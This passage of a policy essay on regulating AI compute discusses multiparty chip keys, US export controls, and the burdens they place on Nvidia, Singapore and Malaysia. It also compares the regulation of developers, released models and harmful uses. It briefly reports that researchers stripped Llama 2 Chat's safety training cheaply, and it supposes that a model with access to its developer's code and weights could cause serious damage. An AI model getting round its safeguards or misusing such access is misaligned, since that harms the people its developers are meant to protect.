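Another answer is to divide the power. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. Some nuclear weapons have locks that work on this principle. No company or government could then start a dangerous run alone, but any key-holder could block a harmless one. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it.

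A reporting rule gives officials information, which they may misuse or lose. A licensing rule also lets them refuse permission, a power they could use to favour some companies over others.

### Lost sales and paperwork

Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion in 2025, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could not use after Washington began requiring an export licence. That loss was unusual because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it. When TSMC and the memory makers are producing at full capacity, a company that must refuse a Chinese order for an ordinary AI chip can usually sell the chip to someone else. Lost sales will matter more if supply catches up with demand, or if Chinese customers switch permanently to Huawei.

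A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that foreign makers of chipmaking tools had used American controls to win new business in China. It recommends that the United States limit further controls that other countries do not share, and offer allies incentives to join. The finding is weaker evidence about AI chips, because American law also covers most of the advanced chips that foreign companies could sell in Nvidia's place.

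Compliance costs are harder to measure. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud companies to need more customer checks and records of individual transactions if Congress extends export controls to remote access. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for guidance and support on the day the November rule took effect. Large providers can spread the cost of lawyers over many customers, so small providers bear the heaviest burden.

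A fixed threshold also reaches more companies as the industry grows. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold that only the largest run exceeds today will in two years cover runs one twenty-fifth the size of the largest. Sastry and colleagues report fears that checks on customers could eventually cover much of the AI industry. They also cite research putting the digital economy at 10% of American output, but most of that economy does not use AI chips, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of chip rules.

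### Singapore and Malaysia

The November rule imposes costs on countries that had no part in writing it. In response, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that American officials could carry out checks there. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used Singapore to get round them. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, although only 1% of the chips were used there. Companies book the sales in Singapore and ship most of the chips straight to other countries.

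Wong therefore expected to manage any loss of this passing trade, but he was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres in Singapore use themselves. In a joint statement covered by AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said they were seeking "trusted access" for Singapore companies. The day after the announcement, Singapore's digital minister and the head of BIS agreed to work out practical arrangements. If these succeed, Singapore will keep its chips in return for more inspections. Otherwise, local companies will have to compete with exempt American ones while they wait for licences.

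Malaysia has more at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the country approved. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). That report came several days before the rule appeared, so lenders were reacting to the smuggling scandal and the prospect of controls.

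An unnamed former project manager in Shanghai gave the most alarming forecast, telling Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". But he also explained that operators reserve far more electricity than they need to lock in the price. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, enough for about 17 million H100s, or most of the AI compute sold worldwide. Developers would probably never have filled all that capacity with AI chips. A property consultant in Johor was less pessimistic, saying that investors have become more selective but have not left.

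Some of the lost business existed only because American law let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, and Malaysia had no reason to expect that to last. But the licence requirement also covers Malaysian companies that serve only Malaysian customers, and these companies have a better claim to be innocent victims.

Malaysia has little power to resist American demands. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, the Malaysian government had its investment agency tell data centres not to serve them. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a separate American requirement that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he refused to extend the requirement to Chinese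 or other foreign companies. He said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip industry.

### What a government may demand

Privacy and property rights limit what a regulator can demand at home. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A cloud provider's customer list is a similar kind of record, so a law requiring providers to hand it over on demand might need to allow such a review.

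It is less clear whether a government can make a company change its product. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Bernabei and colleagues recall that the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could hear the dispute, which left the question open. They expect chip companies to resist compulsory monitoring as Apple did, but note that leading AI developers have been willing to share safety information with the government.

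American officials have more freedom to control exports, but even there their powers have gaps. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people thought BIS lacked authority over cloud access, which helped the bill pass the House in January 2026. BIS issued its November rule without waiting for the bill to become law. The rule avoids part of the problem by regulating the supply of chips to data centres instead of cloud access itself.

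The United States cannot send inspectors abroad without the host country's consent. Allies may refuse if they think safety is a pretext for commercial advantage. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which said Executive Order 14110 would help in "reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities".

### Do current rules follow the proposed safeguards?

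Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards to keep these costs down. The first is to exclude small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI from controls. Training thresholds do this well, since only a few dozen developers come near them, but export rules do it less well. The 2023 rule restricted sales to China of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, because its TPP is about 5,300. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the November licence requirement for five countries has no minimum quantity.

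The second safeguard is to use methods that protect privacy. Nuclear inspectors have developed equipment that can confirm a warhead is real without revealing its design. A chip could likewise report to the regulator only whether a computation followed the rules. No current AI rule requires this. BIS instead collects names, such as the list of Chinese remote users that an exporter of H200s must provide.

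Sastry and colleagues would also reserve advance controls for risks of harm so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. European and Californian law come close to this by concentrating on systemic and catastrophic risks. American export rules restrict a Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory in much the same way, because officials cannot see what a chip is doing after it is exported. The November exemption for recommendation systems is a small step towards basing restrictions on what chips are used for instead of who uses them.

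The authors' fourth recommendation is that regulators review every threshold at least once a year. California's SB 53 requires an annual review of its main definitions. BIS has changed its chip limits often, but in response to trade talks and scandals instead of on a schedule, so companies can't plan for the disruption.

The last safeguard is procedural protection, such as public comment, court review and support for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and a developer fined under the EU's AI Act can appeal to the EU's highest court. American export controls have the weakest procedural protections, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual requirements for public comment and from most ordinary court review. BIS put the November rule into force on the day it was published and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. BIS will then have 29 days to correct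 mistakes before existing data centres need their licences.

### Other places to regulate

Compute is only one place where a government could step in. The table compares it with three others.

| Point of regulation | Can a regulator find it? | Can a regulator stop it? | What triggers the rule? | When does it act? | Which harmless users pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale compute | Usually | Yes, if the holder of the chips obeys | Number of chips, TPP or FLOP | Before or during training | Anyone who needs many AI chips |
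| Developers | Yes, apart from secret projects | Yes, within its own territory | Usually FLOP | Before training or release | A few dozen companies |
| Released models | Yes, once they are public | Only before release | FLOP or test results | Before release | People who build on open models |
| Harmful uses | Often only afterwards | By punishment or shutdown | The harmful act | Mostly after the harm | Few, if the law is precise |

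Rules on developers seem to impose the lightest burden. They apply to a few dozen companies, most of them rich, and can require safety tests or better security without restricting anyone's chips. But they can't reach a developer who is abroad or hiding. Which developers they cover also depends on compute, so they are partly compute regulation.

Rules on released models have to take effect before release, because users can remove safeguards afterward. Sastry and colleagues report that Meta tested Llama 2 Chat extensively for safety, but researchers removed its safeguards with one GPU and $200. A ban on releasing such models would prevent this, but would also take them away from the universities and small companies that rely on them. The US government has recently moved away from restricting models. Morrison Foerster notes that its November rule tightened controls on chips but removed the export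 classification for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created.

Laws against harmful uses burden the fewest innocent people. A court can fine a company whose chatbot defrauds its customers, and the fine deters others. But no fine can make up for a catastrophe, and Sastry and colleagues point out that a model with access to its developer's code and weights might do serious damage while still in internal use. To prevent such harms, a regulator has to act during development or earlier.

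Supporters of early action cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates ingredients as well as weapons. The treaty also shows how to limit the burden of regulation. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty allows this use but requires governments to declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year. Under a similar compute rule, large users would have to report but could continue their work.

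Refusing to sell chips is much harder to defend on the same grounds, because nearly everyone it affects would have used them harmlessly. Supporters may reply that regulators can't identify the dangerous users in advance. That is a good reason to restrict everyone only if one dangerous user could do enough harm to outweigh everyone else's losses.

### What the control is for

Whether premise 6 holds depends on why a government wants to control compute. If the aim is reporting, the premise probably holds, because nobody loses access to chips, few companies are involved, and the main danger is a leak. A government can make that danger fairly small by keeping the threshold high and storing little information.

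Domestic safety rules cost more, but they rely mainly on requirements for developers. Regulators use compute only to identify which companies must run extra tests. If the threshold is wrong, a company runs an unnecessary test or misses a needed one, and regulators can correct the threshold as models come to need less compute.

Denying chips to a rival does the most harm to outsiders, and the loss to Chinese users is deliberate. The benefit is a longer American lead, which some people value highly and others don't value at all. An official in Washington and one in Kuala Lumpur could agree on every estimate of chips, sales and delays and still disagree about whether the policy is worth it.

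An international agreement would spread the burden more fairly, since countries would consent to it, but it would need the most intrusive checks. It would also take time. ChatGPT is four years old, while Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 to serious talks, and another four before the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute came into force.

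Such an agreement would also conflict with the first of the five safeguards. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100s, so university laboratories and small companies would have to register too. That burden is small compared with the danger if small sites are as dangerous as MIRI believes, but otherwise inspectors would be watching thousands of harmless users for very little benefit.
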